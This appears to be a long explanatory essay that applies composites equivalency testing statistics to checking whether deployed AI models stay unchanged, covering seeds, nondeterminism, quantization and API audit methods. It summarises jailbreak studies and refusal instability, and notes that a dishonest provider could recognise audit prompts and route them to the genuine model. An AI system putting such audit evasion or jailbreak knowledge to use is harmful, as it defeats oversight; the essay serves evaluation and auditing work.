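Tomblin and colleagues therefore allow one retest for each property. A property is finally rejected only if it fails twice, which has a nominal probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, for an unchanged material. For a program of 40 independent tests, the retest cuts the chance of at least one final failure from 87% to about 10%. The company may retest only the properties that failed. If more than half of the properties failed, Tomblin and colleagues recommend repeating the whole program, so that the results can start a new qualification database.

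The 0.25% figure is probably too low, because the two rounds are not fully independent. Both use the same baseline, so a baseline that happened to come out high makes both rounds harder to pass. A weak batch has the same effect if the retest draws on it again. A retest also gives a material that really is weaker a second chance to pass.

Batch acceptance, the check on each delivery of prepreg, uses the same formulas with α at 1%. One retest lowers the nominal rate of wrongly failing a good batch to 0.01%. The lower α makes sense because a company tests a new cure cycle once but tests deliveries for as long as it buys the material. At the 5% used for equivalency, it would wrongly fail about five good batches in every hundred on each property before any retest, compared with about one at 1%. The purpose also differs, since batch acceptance is meant to catch large variations in a material whose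 recipe and process should not have changed.

The example's baseline (mean 100, standard deviation 6) gives these limits:

| Use | New coupons | α | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | Limit for mean | Limit for weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalency, minimum | 8 | 5% | 0.6790 | 2.7000 | 95.9 | 83.8 |
| Equivalency, larger sample | 16 | 5% | 0.4834 | 2.9323 | 97.1 | 82.4 |
| Batch acceptance, minimum | 3 | 1% | 1.4666 | 2.9027 | 91.2 | 82.6 |
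| Batch acceptance, recommended | 5 | 1% | 1.1425 | 3.0715 | 93.1 | 81.6 |

The limit for the mean rises with more coupons, because the average of a larger sample varies less. The limit for the weakest coupon falls, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an unusually weak one. A delivery that averages 94 would pass with three or five coupons, but a new cure cycle with the same average would fail.

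### A changed cure cycle

Clarkson's report compares two cure cycles for MTM45-1, a carbon-fibre fabric prepreg. The supplier made and tested the new panels at its plant in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and the FAA witnessed the tests. Of the 40 comparisons with enough data, 27 passed outright, three passed only with the modified CV, and ten failed even with it. Eight other comparisons were excluded because they had too few coupons.

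The table shows the ten failures. Warp is the lengthwise direction of the fabric and fill the crosswise direction.

| Property | Condition | Change in mean from baseline | Missed the modified limit by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp tension strength | 250°F, damp | −12.4% | 8.6% |
| Warp tension stiffness | 250°F, damp | −11.5% | 4.6% |
| Fill compression stiffness | 200°F, dry | +9.9% | 3.4% |
| Shear strength at 5% strain | Room temperature | −7.2% | 3.2% |
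| Fill compression stiffness | 200°F, damp | +8.9% | 2.5% |
| Fill tension stiffness | Room temperature | +6.3% | 1.7% |
| Fill tension stiffness | 200°F, damp | +5.7% | 0.8% |
| Warp compression strength | Room temperature | −4.8% | 0.8% |
| Fill tension stiffness | −65°F | +4.9% | 0.2% |
| Shear strength at 0.2% offset | Room temperature | −4.6% | 0.2% |

NCAMP grades failures by how far they miss the limit. A strength that misses by 5% or less is a mild failure, and one that misses by more than 25% is extreme. For stiffness the thresholds are 4% and 20%. Eight of the ten failures were mild, and the other two, both in warp tension at 250°F, were "mild to moderate". The scale can make a change look smaller than it is because it measures from the limit rather than the baseline. The warp tension strength missed its limit by 8.6% but was 12.4% below the original material's.

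Clarkson also counts the failures. Two identical materials should fail about two of 40 independent tests. The chance of five or more failures is less than 5%, and the chance of ten or more is 0.002%. The tests are not fully independent, since one coupon may supply both a strength and a stiffness, so failures tend to occur together and the chance of ten or more is higher than 0.002%. Still, ten is twice the five failures at which Clarkson says one could call the materials "not equivalent" with 95% confidence.

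The direction of the changes is further evidence of a real difference. Five of the six stiffness comparisons in the fill direction failed because the new panels were too stiff. All eight fill strengths also rose, by 8% to 24%, but all passed because the strength test has no upper limit. Clarkson notes that higher values may indicate a difference between the materials even though they are not considered a problem.

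Clarkson leaves the decision on whether the two cures are equivalent overall to the aircraft manufacturer or the certifying agency, not NCAMP. They should consider how many properties failed, how badly, and whether the failures form a pattern. She says a failure rate well above 5% means one should not assume equivalency and justifies some retesting. The part's intended use matters too. A manufacturer whose part never gets near 250°F might set aside the two worst results, but it would still have to deal with the lower shear and compression strengths at room temperature. Tomblin and colleagues advise giving more weight to properties that usually govern a design, such as tensile strength.

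### A new part fabricator

*7781 E765 Glass 293gsm Prepreg at 38% Equivalency Statistical Analysis Report* (Chavez-Salas, 2025) reports a much cleaner result. Park Aerospace made panels from a glass-fabric prepreg at its plant in Newton, Kansas, and NCAMP compared them with the original panels from the AGATE program. Park used three batches of material, more than the minimum of one, and a different vacuum bag arrangement.

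All 23 comparisons with enough data passed, 21 of them outright. The other two were stiffness measurements at 180°F, which exceeded their ordinary limits by 1.1% and 1.9%. Their baseline coupons had agreed unusually closely, with CVs of about 1.2% and 0.7%. Raising both CVs to 6% widened the limits enough for both measurements to pass, one of them narrowly. Cured ply thickness also passed only with the modified CV. Two of the four measurements of the glass transition temperature, at which the resin softens, passed under a separate rule that allows a difference of 18°F (10°C).

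As with the changed cure, some properties passed despite large differences from the baseline. Fill tension strength was 22% to 29% higher in all three conditions. Because the new panels were stronger in this respect, a designer could still safely use the original allowable.

Six comparisons at −65°F did not count because the baseline had too few coupons, in some cases only two. In one of these, warp compression stiffness, the new panels were 9% stiffer than the baseline and failed even the modified limit. Testing more coupons from the new panels could not have made that result conclusive, because the shortage was in the baseline.

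The 23 comparisons also leave out shear within the plane of the fabric. Chavez-Salas explains that, according to Park's historical data, nobody could reproduce the shear values in the original AGATE report. NCAMP therefore dropped them from the comparison. It used a different test method to establish replacement allowables from Park's panels, with 18 coupons in each of four conditions.

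## What does passing an equivalency test prove?

Park's glass prepreg passed all 23 comparisons that had enough data, and Chavez-Salas concludes that one would consider it equivalent to the original with 95% confidence. The statistics do not support that conclusion, because the 95% is the chance that an unchanged material passes a given test. A designer who relies on the old strength values needs to know how often a changed material would fail, which the 95% does not measure.

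In an equivalency test, the material is presumed unchanged unless the results show a difference. It can therefore pass because it hasn't changed, or because the laboratory tested too few coupons to distinguish a change from the scatter in the results.

### The chance of catching a real loss

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Chavez-Salas writes that the risk of passing a changed material is not easily computed or controlled. It depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance. But one can calculate the power for a chosen size. *OC Curves for Various Methods for Comparing Two Sets of Data* describes how to plot power against the true difference when an agency checks a contractor's test results.

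Take the earlier example, with a baseline mean of 100, a standard deviation of 6 and eight new coupons, and suppose the change has really lowered the mean strength to 95. The property fails if the new coupons average less than 95.93. The standard deviation of such an average is $6/\sqrt{8} = 2.12$, so the chance of this is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{95.93 - 95}{2.12}\right) = \Phi(0.44) = 67\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit on the weakest coupon catches about another 2%, which brings the total to 69%. With the retest rule, the property must fail twice before the company loses the argument, and the chance of that is 0.69 × 0.69, or 48%. A material that has lost 5% of its strength is slightly more likely to pass than to fail.

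The calculation assumes normally distributed strengths, an exactly known baseline, unchanged scatter, and independent coupons and test rounds. The table gives results for other losses and sample sizes, with the chance of failing both rounds in brackets. It includes four coupons, which is below the minimum for a strength test, to show the trend.

| True loss of mean strength | 4 coupons | 8 coupons | 16 coupons |
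|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (0.25%) | 5% (0.25%) | 5% (0.25%) |
| 2% | 14% (2%) | 20% (4%) | 31% (9%) |
| 5% | 45% (20%) | 69% (48%) | 92% (85%) |
| 10% | 93% (87%) | over 99% (over 99%) | over 99% (over 99%) |

The top row is the same throughout because the method fixes the chance of rejecting an unchanged material at 5%, whatever the sample size. With fewer coupons, the limit on the mean has to be lower, falling from 97.1 with sixteen coupons to 94.3 with four. A company that wants to pass therefore has a reason to test as few coupons as the rules allow. Tomblin and colleagues strongly recommend testing more than the minimum because this catches more bad materials without rejecting more good ones.

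More scatter also makes detection less likely. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 6, a test of eight coupons would detect the 5% loss only 34% of the time in one round. Using the modified coefficient of variation also lowers the figures for eight coupons, from 69% and 48% to about 56% and 31%.

In the example, testing eight coupons would catch a loss of about 7.5% in 95% of cases, or a loss of about 8% if the material gets a retest, so a pass is good evidence against larger losses. The 8% figure follows from the number of coupons, the scatter and the 5% cut-off, and nobody chose it as a tolerable loss.

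A pass is only modest evidence against smaller losses. Suppose an engineer thinks a change has a 20% chance of reducing strength by 5% and will otherwise have no effect. After a pass under the retest rule, the chance of that loss is still about 12%. Much of the assurance has to come from the engineer's reasons for thinking the loss unlikely before the test, such as knowledge of the resin and the cure.

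Tomblin and colleagues point out that if a more skilful laboratory does the second set of tests, its better results may also conceal a real decline. In the example, if the second laboratory's technique raised every result by 3%, a material that had lost 5% would appear to have lost about 2%. The chance of detecting the loss in one round would then fall from 69% to little more than 20%.

### Many properties at once

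If 60 independent properties are unchanged and each is tested at the 5% level, about three will fail before any retest. The retest lowers the expected number of failures to 0.15.

Because chance failures are so common, Chavez-Salas says that a program should allow a few failed tests if they are not severe. This is reasonable, but it can let a real loss in a single property go unnoticed. Suppose one of the 60 properties has fallen by 5% and the other 59 are unchanged. The expected number of failures in the first round rises only from 3.0 to 3.6, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. Checking severity doesn't help much either, because an average 5% below the original misses the ordinary limit by only 1%, well inside NCAMP's "mild" category.

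A loss that affects every property is much easier to detect. If all 60 properties were strengths and each had fallen by 2%, about 12 would fail the first round instead of the three expected from an unchanged material. An unchanged material would produce seven or more failures only about 3% of the time. Retesting the failed properties would leave only two or three of the 12 counted as failures. The first-round count is worth keeping because an engineer who looked only at the final results would miss most of the evidence.

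Requiring stronger evidence before declaring a difference would reduce the number of false alarms. With 60 properties and a cut-off of 0.1% for each, the chance of any false failure in the first round is about 6%. But with the same number of coupons, the limit on the mean drops to 93.0, and the chance of catching a 5% loss in one property drops from 69% to 18%.

### Putting the burden of proof on the new version

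A margin-based equivalence test starts from the opposite presumption, that the new version differs by more than a stated margin, and the company must produce data that show otherwise. If too much and too little of a property are both harmful, the new version must pass two one-sided tests, one showing that the property is not too low and the other that it is not too high. The standards organisation ASTM (2016) names this procedure in its guidance for laboratories that want to replace a test method with a modified one.

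The best-known example is the rule for generic medicines. The manufacturer gives volunteers the original drug and the generic, and measures the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration. For each measure, it calculates the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, with a 90% confidence interval. Regulators generally accept the generic as bioequivalent if both intervals lie entirely between 80% and 125%. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so this is the same as passing two one-sided tests at 5%. The upper limit is 125% because 1/0.80 is 1.25, so the rule gives the same result if the ratio is inverted.

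A generic with an average ratio of 80% would fail because half of its interval would lie below the 80% limit, although people sometimes take the rule to mean that a generic may be 20% weaker. A ratio of 90% with an interval from 78% to 104% also fails, even though the difference between the products is not statistically significant. A ratio of 95% with an interval from 92% to 98% passes, although the difference is significant.

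The two kinds of test can also disagree about composites. Tomblin and colleagues passed the compression stiffness of their carbon-fibre fabric by comparing four new coupons with six old ones. Chavez-Salas found that the warp tension stiffness of Park's panels at 180°F failed its ordinary limits, with eight coupons on each side that agreed closely. One can calculate 90% intervals from the published means and standard deviations and apply a margin of 5% either way, chosen here only for illustration.

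| Stiffness | Difference from baseline | 90% interval | Ordinary equivalency test | Test with a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon fabric, compression | +4.4% | +0.1% to +8.6% | Pass | Fail |
| Park's glass fabric, warp tension | +2.3% | +1.4% to +3.1% | Fail | Pass |

The equivalency test passed the result that leaves room for a large change and failed the one that rules it out. Park's result later passed under the modified coefficient of variation, but only because that method treats precise measurements as if they were less precise. The fixed band of 5% to 7% that Tomblin and colleagues allow for stiffness applies to the measured average without accounting for its uncertainty, and the carbon fabric would pass that test too.

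Strength matters mainly in one direction, so the natural choice is a non-inferiority test, the one-sided form, which shows that the new version is not worse by more than the margin. With a margin of 5% and the usual eight coupons, the new average would have to reach

$$95 + 1.645 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{8}} = 98.5$$

compared with 95.9 in the equivalency test. A material that had really lost 5% would then pass only 5% of the time. ASTM calls the chance of such a false pass the consumer's risk, and its method sets that risk directly at a low level.

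The drawback is that companies can fail this test even when their materials haven't changed. An unchanged material would pass about half the time with four coupons, 76% of the time with eight, and 95% of the time with sixteen. Because a smaller sample makes passing harder, the company has a reason to collect more data.

Testing many properties requires more coupons. If all 60 have to pass, a material that really has lost 5% in one of them still has at most a 5% chance of passing, without a stricter cut-off. But giving an unchanged material a 90% chance of passing all 60 takes about 30 coupons per property, or 1,800 in total, compared with 480 at the equivalency test's minimum of eight per property. These figures again treat the baseline as exact, so a real program would need more coupons.

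### Choosing a margin

How large the margin should be depends on what happens if the new version really is worse by that amount, so it can't be worked out from the statistics. The 20% in the bioequivalence rule reflects a general judgement that, for most drugs, a smaller difference in exposure won't matter to patients. Where a small change in dose can do harm, regulators use a narrower range.

For composites, one could start from the allowable. Suppose the published B-basis value is 85.9, which is what ten baseline coupons would give in the example. If the scatter stays at 6, at least 90% of the new material will exceed 85.9 as long as its mean is at least

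$$85.9 + 1.282 \times 6 = 93.6$$

A loss of more than 6.4% would therefore make the published value false. But 6.4% is too generous as a margin. The allowable is low partly because ten coupons give an uncertain estimate of the baseline, whose true mean may be below 100, and using the whole 6.4% would give up the protection against that error. An engineer might settle on 3% instead. Halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of coupons needed, so a 90% chance of passing an unchanged material would take about 35 coupons at 3%, compared with 13 at 5%.

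The margin also has to suit the part. A 5% loss of strength may be harmless where stiffness governs the design, but serious at a bolt hole where strength governs it. Whoever sets the margin should do so before seeing the results, because they may otherwise be tempted to choose one that the new material happens to meet.

A margin may also accept slightly worse performance in exchange for a saving. ASTM gives the example of a laboratory procedure that is slightly less precise than the old one but cheaper or faster. The laboratory can decide for itself whether that trade is worthwhile. A margin is harder to justify when one party gets the saving and another bears the added risk, as when a cheaper curing process leaves passengers with a weaker part.

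### Small losses that add up

Suppose a supplier changes its material ten times, each change costs 2% of the strength, and engineers compare each version only with the one before. The tenth version has

$$0.98^{10} = 0.817$$

or about 82% of the original strength. Every comparison involves a loss of only 2%, which eight coupons and a retest would reject 4% of the time. The chance that all ten versions pass is about two in three, even if the engineers know each predecessor's strength exactly.

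If they compare every version with the original instead, the test is soon likely to detect the loss. The third version is 5.9% below the baseline, and the test would detect this 82% of the time in one round, or 67% of the time if a retest is allowed. By the fifth version the loss is nearly 10%, and the chance of detecting it is about 99% even with a retest.

A margin-based test does not prevent this kind of drift if each new version is compared only with the one before it. With a 5% margin, ten successive losses of 5% would leave about 60% of the original performance. The margin has to limit the total change from the version that supports the safety claim.

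### How composites practice makes up for a weak test

Composites engineers can reasonably answer much of this by saying that nobody relies on the equivalency test alone. Chavez-Salas warns that using NCAMP's specifications does not guarantee performance, and expects users to monitor their processes statistically and take part in decisions about changes, in addition to the continuing tests and audits.

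The first safeguard is comparing current material with a fixed baseline. Ward and colleagues make the supplier responsible for showing that current material, made to the baseline process, is statistically equivalent to the original. NCAMP compared Park's panels with the original AGATE panels, so any small losses that had built up over the years between them should have appeared as one larger difference.

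In practice the baseline can change. Ward and colleagues recommend adding the results of 12 production batches to the first three and recalculating the limits, then updating them after every ten further sets of results, because the first batches often come from a process that doesn't fully represent normal production. But a slow decline in the results could also lower the limits. If 15 batches averaged 100 and the next ten averaged 95, the combined mean would be 98, and the limit for eight coupons would fall from 95.9 to 93.9. Ward and colleagues therefore require the supplier to keep the original data permanently and analyse the batch results for signs of change. They recommend recalculating the allowables only if the material's mean or scatter has changed significantly.

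Continuing batch tests add evidence that a single equivalency program can't provide. Testing five coupons from one delivery at the 1% cut-off would catch a 5% loss only about 26% of the time, or 7% if failures are retested. But ten deliveries supply 50 coupons, and their average has a standard error of only 0.85, so a drop of 5 would stand out clearly. The drop would still be more than four standard errors if a quarter of the variance came from differences between batches. These results also come from several production runs, whereas an equivalency program may use only one batch.

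For this to work, someone has to look at the results together. Ward and colleagues expect suppliers to plot the key properties and process settings on control charts, investigate trends that don't look random and start a review as results approach the limits. If a supplier has earned permission to test less often and a key property goes out of control, it must return to full testing. They are also stricter about retesting batches. A retest requires a reason, such as an abnormality during the test or a badly prepared specimen, and the supplier must tell every customer who receives a retested batch.

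Process control matters most for properties that the laboratory doesn't test. Clarkson (2019), in *Solvay (Formerly Advanced Composites Group) MTM45-1/IM7-145*, compares two cures of a carbon-fibre tape and lists several planned tests that the company did not carry out, including compression of panels with a hole and, for one of the panel cures, compression after an impact. The other results, however good, could not show directly that these properties had been preserved. The report is marked for reference only, not for certification.

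A company that passes every equivalency test has shown equivalency only for simple specimens, so Tomblin and colleagues suggest testing some simple laminates with notches before it invests in tooling.

Tomblin and colleagues allow engineers reviewing the tests to override a statistical result. When the manufacturer or the certifying agency judges overall equivalence, it is effectively choosing a margin. The reviewers can fit that margin to the part and draw on evidence that no formula includes, but they choose it after seeing the results, and often after the company has paid for the change.

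## What would have to stay fixed for an AI model's test results to hold?

An equivalency test needs a fixed baseline, which aircraft engineers define with three documents. An AI developer has more to specify. A test of an AI model is a test of a set of weights running on particular hardware and software, usually with standing instructions, tools and filters. The result applies to that whole setup, and a change to any part can put the result out of date.

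### The parts to control

The table lists the main factors that determine how a deployed system behaves and pairs each with its nearest counterpart in composites. The pairings are an analogy, not an established standard.

| Part | Can the developer record and freeze it? | Can an outsider check it? | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes. Copies are exact, and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) reveals any alteration | Yes, with access to the file; otherwise only through statistical tests | The cured material |
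| Training data and recipe | It can record them, but repeating them does not reproduce the weights | Only if the developer publishes them or admits an auditor | PCD |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) | Yes, since it is only text | Only if the developer publishes it, though tests may reveal a change | Process specification |
| Tools, such as web search or a database | Partly. It can freeze its own code but not a live website | Partly, by using them | Process specification |
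| Safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers | Yes, but new attacks create pressure to update them | Partly, by probing them | Batch acceptance tests, loosely |
| Serving stack | It can record the stack, but freezing it means giving up faster software and new hardware | Only through statistical tests or with the provider's help | Process specification, especially the cure cycle |

The system prompt, tools and serving stack belong in the process specification because they shape the model's behavior after its weights are trained, much as layup and cure shape prepreg after it leaves the factory. A company that buys access to a model and adds its own prompt and tools is like the part maker. The AI case is harder because a panel is cured only once, while a provider runs the serving stack again for every request, so the process can change after testing ends.

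The material specification, which sets test limits for each delivery, has no good counterpart among AI models. Providers typically let customers choose a fixed version of a model through an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that developers, researchers and regulators then assume the model stays the same. But a version name comes without test limits, so customers have no standard for checking the model they receive.

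### Copies and reruns

Copying a model's weights removes the variation that makes composites engineers test several batches of material. An AI developer can also deploy the same weights it tested. Composites engineers can't do the equivalent, because the test breaks the coupon and the wing has to be made from other material.

Rerunning the training recipe with a different seed produces a different model, because the seed is a number that fixes both the random values training starts from and the random order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (individual weights). Runs of the same size differed only in their seeds. Their average accuracy was consistent, apart from two runs in which the training error had suddenly spiked. Their individual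 answers matched much less well, with agreement between runs settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, two runs would give the same answer to about five questions in eight.

Safety behaviour varies in the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They took 75 models of a billion parameters, covering 25 sets of training data with three seeds each, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They then sampled 20 responses from all 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and measured how closely the models' failure rates matched from prompt to prompt:

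| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 |
| The same training data, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Training on the same data therefore did little to make models from different runs share weaknesses. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of such pairs. Reusing the seed hardly helped either. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from its original seed, and the resulting models correlated at 0.844 with each other and with the original, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that data. Parallel calculations on graphics chips (GPUs) are not perfectly repeatable, and tiny differences can grow over a long run. Retraining a model from a complete PCD, including the seed, would not reproduce its weaknesses.

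The overall failure rate depended more on the data, which accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance between models. But a single model still gave an imprecise estimate of its recipe's average failure rate, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Using three training runs reduced the standard error to 2.0 points. NCAMP tests at least three batches for a similar reason.

Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed also gives different results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five fine-tuned models that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds was roughly twice the 3.4-point sampling error expected from a 1,000-question test. A developer who compares one old model with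 one new one could easily mistake this variation for the effect of an update.

Nobody knows how far these figures apply to the largest commercial models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Chang and colleagues measured a gap only slightly smaller at a billion parameters than at 150 million. Evidence at larger sizes is scarce because the training runs are expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten runs at seven billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

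### The same weights on different servers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible token. Even at a temperature setting of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same question can get different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ very slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is placed in. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

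*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how model outputs vary across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% at temperature zero, and reasoning models' answers diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem. The competition has 30 problems, so 9% is about three of them.

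Developers can largely remove this variation by calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, but this takes more memory and time. They can also reduce it with software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, but this makes the main calculations about 20% slower, and results can still differ between types of chip.

Refusals are unstable too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance at temperature zero when only the sampling seed changed. The seed should have no effect at that setting, so numerical differences are a likely cause. At a temperature of 1, the range was 12% to 24%. A single response to a dangerous prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will respond next time.

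### Level accuracy, different answers

To save money, a provider may quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. The usual check is whether average accuracy stays the same, and it usually does. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compression changed accuracy by 2% or less in most cases, while 5% or more of the answers could flip from right to wrong or the reverse, and up to 13.6% under some methods. The flips in each direction roughly cancelled out. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, where 4-bit quantization flipped 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images, or about 3%. The same kind of disagreement appears between retrained models, where researchers call it churn (*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, 2026).

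Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and its developer adds a filter to block the 50 that got through. The provider then quantizes the model, and 5% of the results flip, 25 in each direction. The model still refuses 950, but half of its 50 failures are new and the filter doesn't cover them. A comparison of averages, which is how composites engineers test stiffness, would find no change. The AI developer can detect the change by giving both versions the same requests and comparing their responses to each one. A laboratory can't do this with a coupon that breaks in the first test.

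Flips are more likely on questions where the original model had low confidence. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites evidence that quantization reduces confidence most on those questions. Borderline requests are therefore a sensible place to look for changes in safety behaviour.

### Faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. It traced the problems to infrastructure, not to the models themselves:

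- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.
- On 25 August, engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
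- In late August, new code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed it because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

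Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The effect on scores could also be too small to detect. If an evaluation sends 1,000 requests and 0.8% of them go wrong, the score drops by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points on a score of 80%. Some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

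The servers were not identical, but anyone classifying the load-balancing change by the composites scheme would probably have put it at Level 0, along with a move to another storage site with identical conditions. Anthropic has since said it will continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve its users, which resembles the continuing batch tests on prepreg.

In March and April 2026, Anthropic received similar complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, although the API and the serving layer beneath it were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. And a new line in the system prompt told the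 model to keep its answers short. Anthropic had tested that line for several weeks without finding a problem, but when it later ran a broader set of evaluations, the score on one fell by 3%. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Both accounts come from the company itself and concern the quality of answers, not safety. But they are direct evidence that a short instruction or a server setting can matter as much as a change to the weights, and that a developer's existing tests may not detect the effect.

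### Is the API still serving the same model?

Outsiders usually see only the text that an API returns. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of that text with a sample from a reference copy of the model. For answers to the same prompt, let $k$ measure how many positions contain the same token. The distance between the reference $P$ and the API $Q$ is

$$D = E[k(P,P')] + E[k(Q,Q')] - 2E[k(P,Q)]$$

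where $E$ is an average over pairs of answers, and $P'$ and $Q'$ are second answers from the same source. If both sources are the same model, answers match across them as often as within them, and $D$ is zero apart from chance.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4% at the 5% cut-off. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (API addresses, each serving one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a 1% cut-off and passed any endpoint that matched either the 16-bit or the 32-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

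A pass on this test, as on an equivalency test, may mean only that the sample was too small. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller is serving the model faithfully.

Chauvin and colleagues made a much more sensitive test for the minority of APIs that also return token probabilities. They send the letter "x", ask for one token and compare the average probabilities from ten requests with those from ten earlier ones. Given one changed and one unchanged model, their test gave the changed one the higher score 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 instead of $146. Over four months they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints,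 34 of them in models with public weights. But no provider confirmed any of the changes, and the test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware.

For some purposes that sensitivity is a drawback, because honest providers don't all serve a model in the same way. *KBF* (2026) describes a test designed to tolerate these differences by checking which facts a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge. The test caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though 16 controls are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

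*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the acceptable variation explicitly. Mei and colleagues run the advertised model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which differ in temperature, precision and other settings, and set the alarm threshold so that all of them would normally pass. The test then counts responses that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. In 13 of 16 cases, it had at least a 69% chance, with 200 requests, of catching a provider that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. When Mei and colleagues calibrated an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same variation, it caught none of the 10% substitutions. However, their own test almost never detected the previous release of one model, served from the developer's own platform, when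 the answers were longer.

A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. Cryptographic proofs would prevent this, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes to prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. They add that one that needs less computation still requires the provider's cooperation.

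### Why identity is not the same as acceptable similarity

A system can fail an identity test because of a harmless change. Chauvin and colleagues flagged one endpoint where the text of the tokens had changed but the probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. A system can also pass a tolerant test after a change that matters. Mei and colleagues count 4-bit versions as legitimate, which is reasonable for checking whether a provider is cheating its customers. But a 4-bit version may answer several percent of questions differently, and a safety case may depend on some of those answers.

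The size of a difference also doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart because they failed in different ways, even though their accuracy was equally poor.

If two weight files have the same hash, every property of the weights carries over, including those nobody thought to test, and only the rest of the system still needs checking. Evidence of similarity is weaker because it covers only the properties somebody measured, plus whatever we can infer from how small the change was. Composites engineers rely on the PCD to cover the properties they don't measure.

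An updated model is meant to be different, so it should fail any sensitive identity test. Its developer needs margin-based tests of each property the safety case relies on. Identity tests are useful between updates, when they can help confirm that the system in service is still the one the developer evaluated.

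## How much can a small update change a model's behaviour?

Composites engineers can sort changes into levels partly because larger changes tend to have larger effects. Raising a prepreg's resin content by 3% usually alters the cured ply more than raising it by 1%, so a 2% threshold is roughly reasonable. An AI developer who wanted a similar scheme would need a similar measure of an update's size. The obvious candidates are the number of training examples, the amount of training and the number of weights the update adjusts. A developer can record all three before release, but experiments so far suggest that none of them predicts side effects well.

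### Lost refusals

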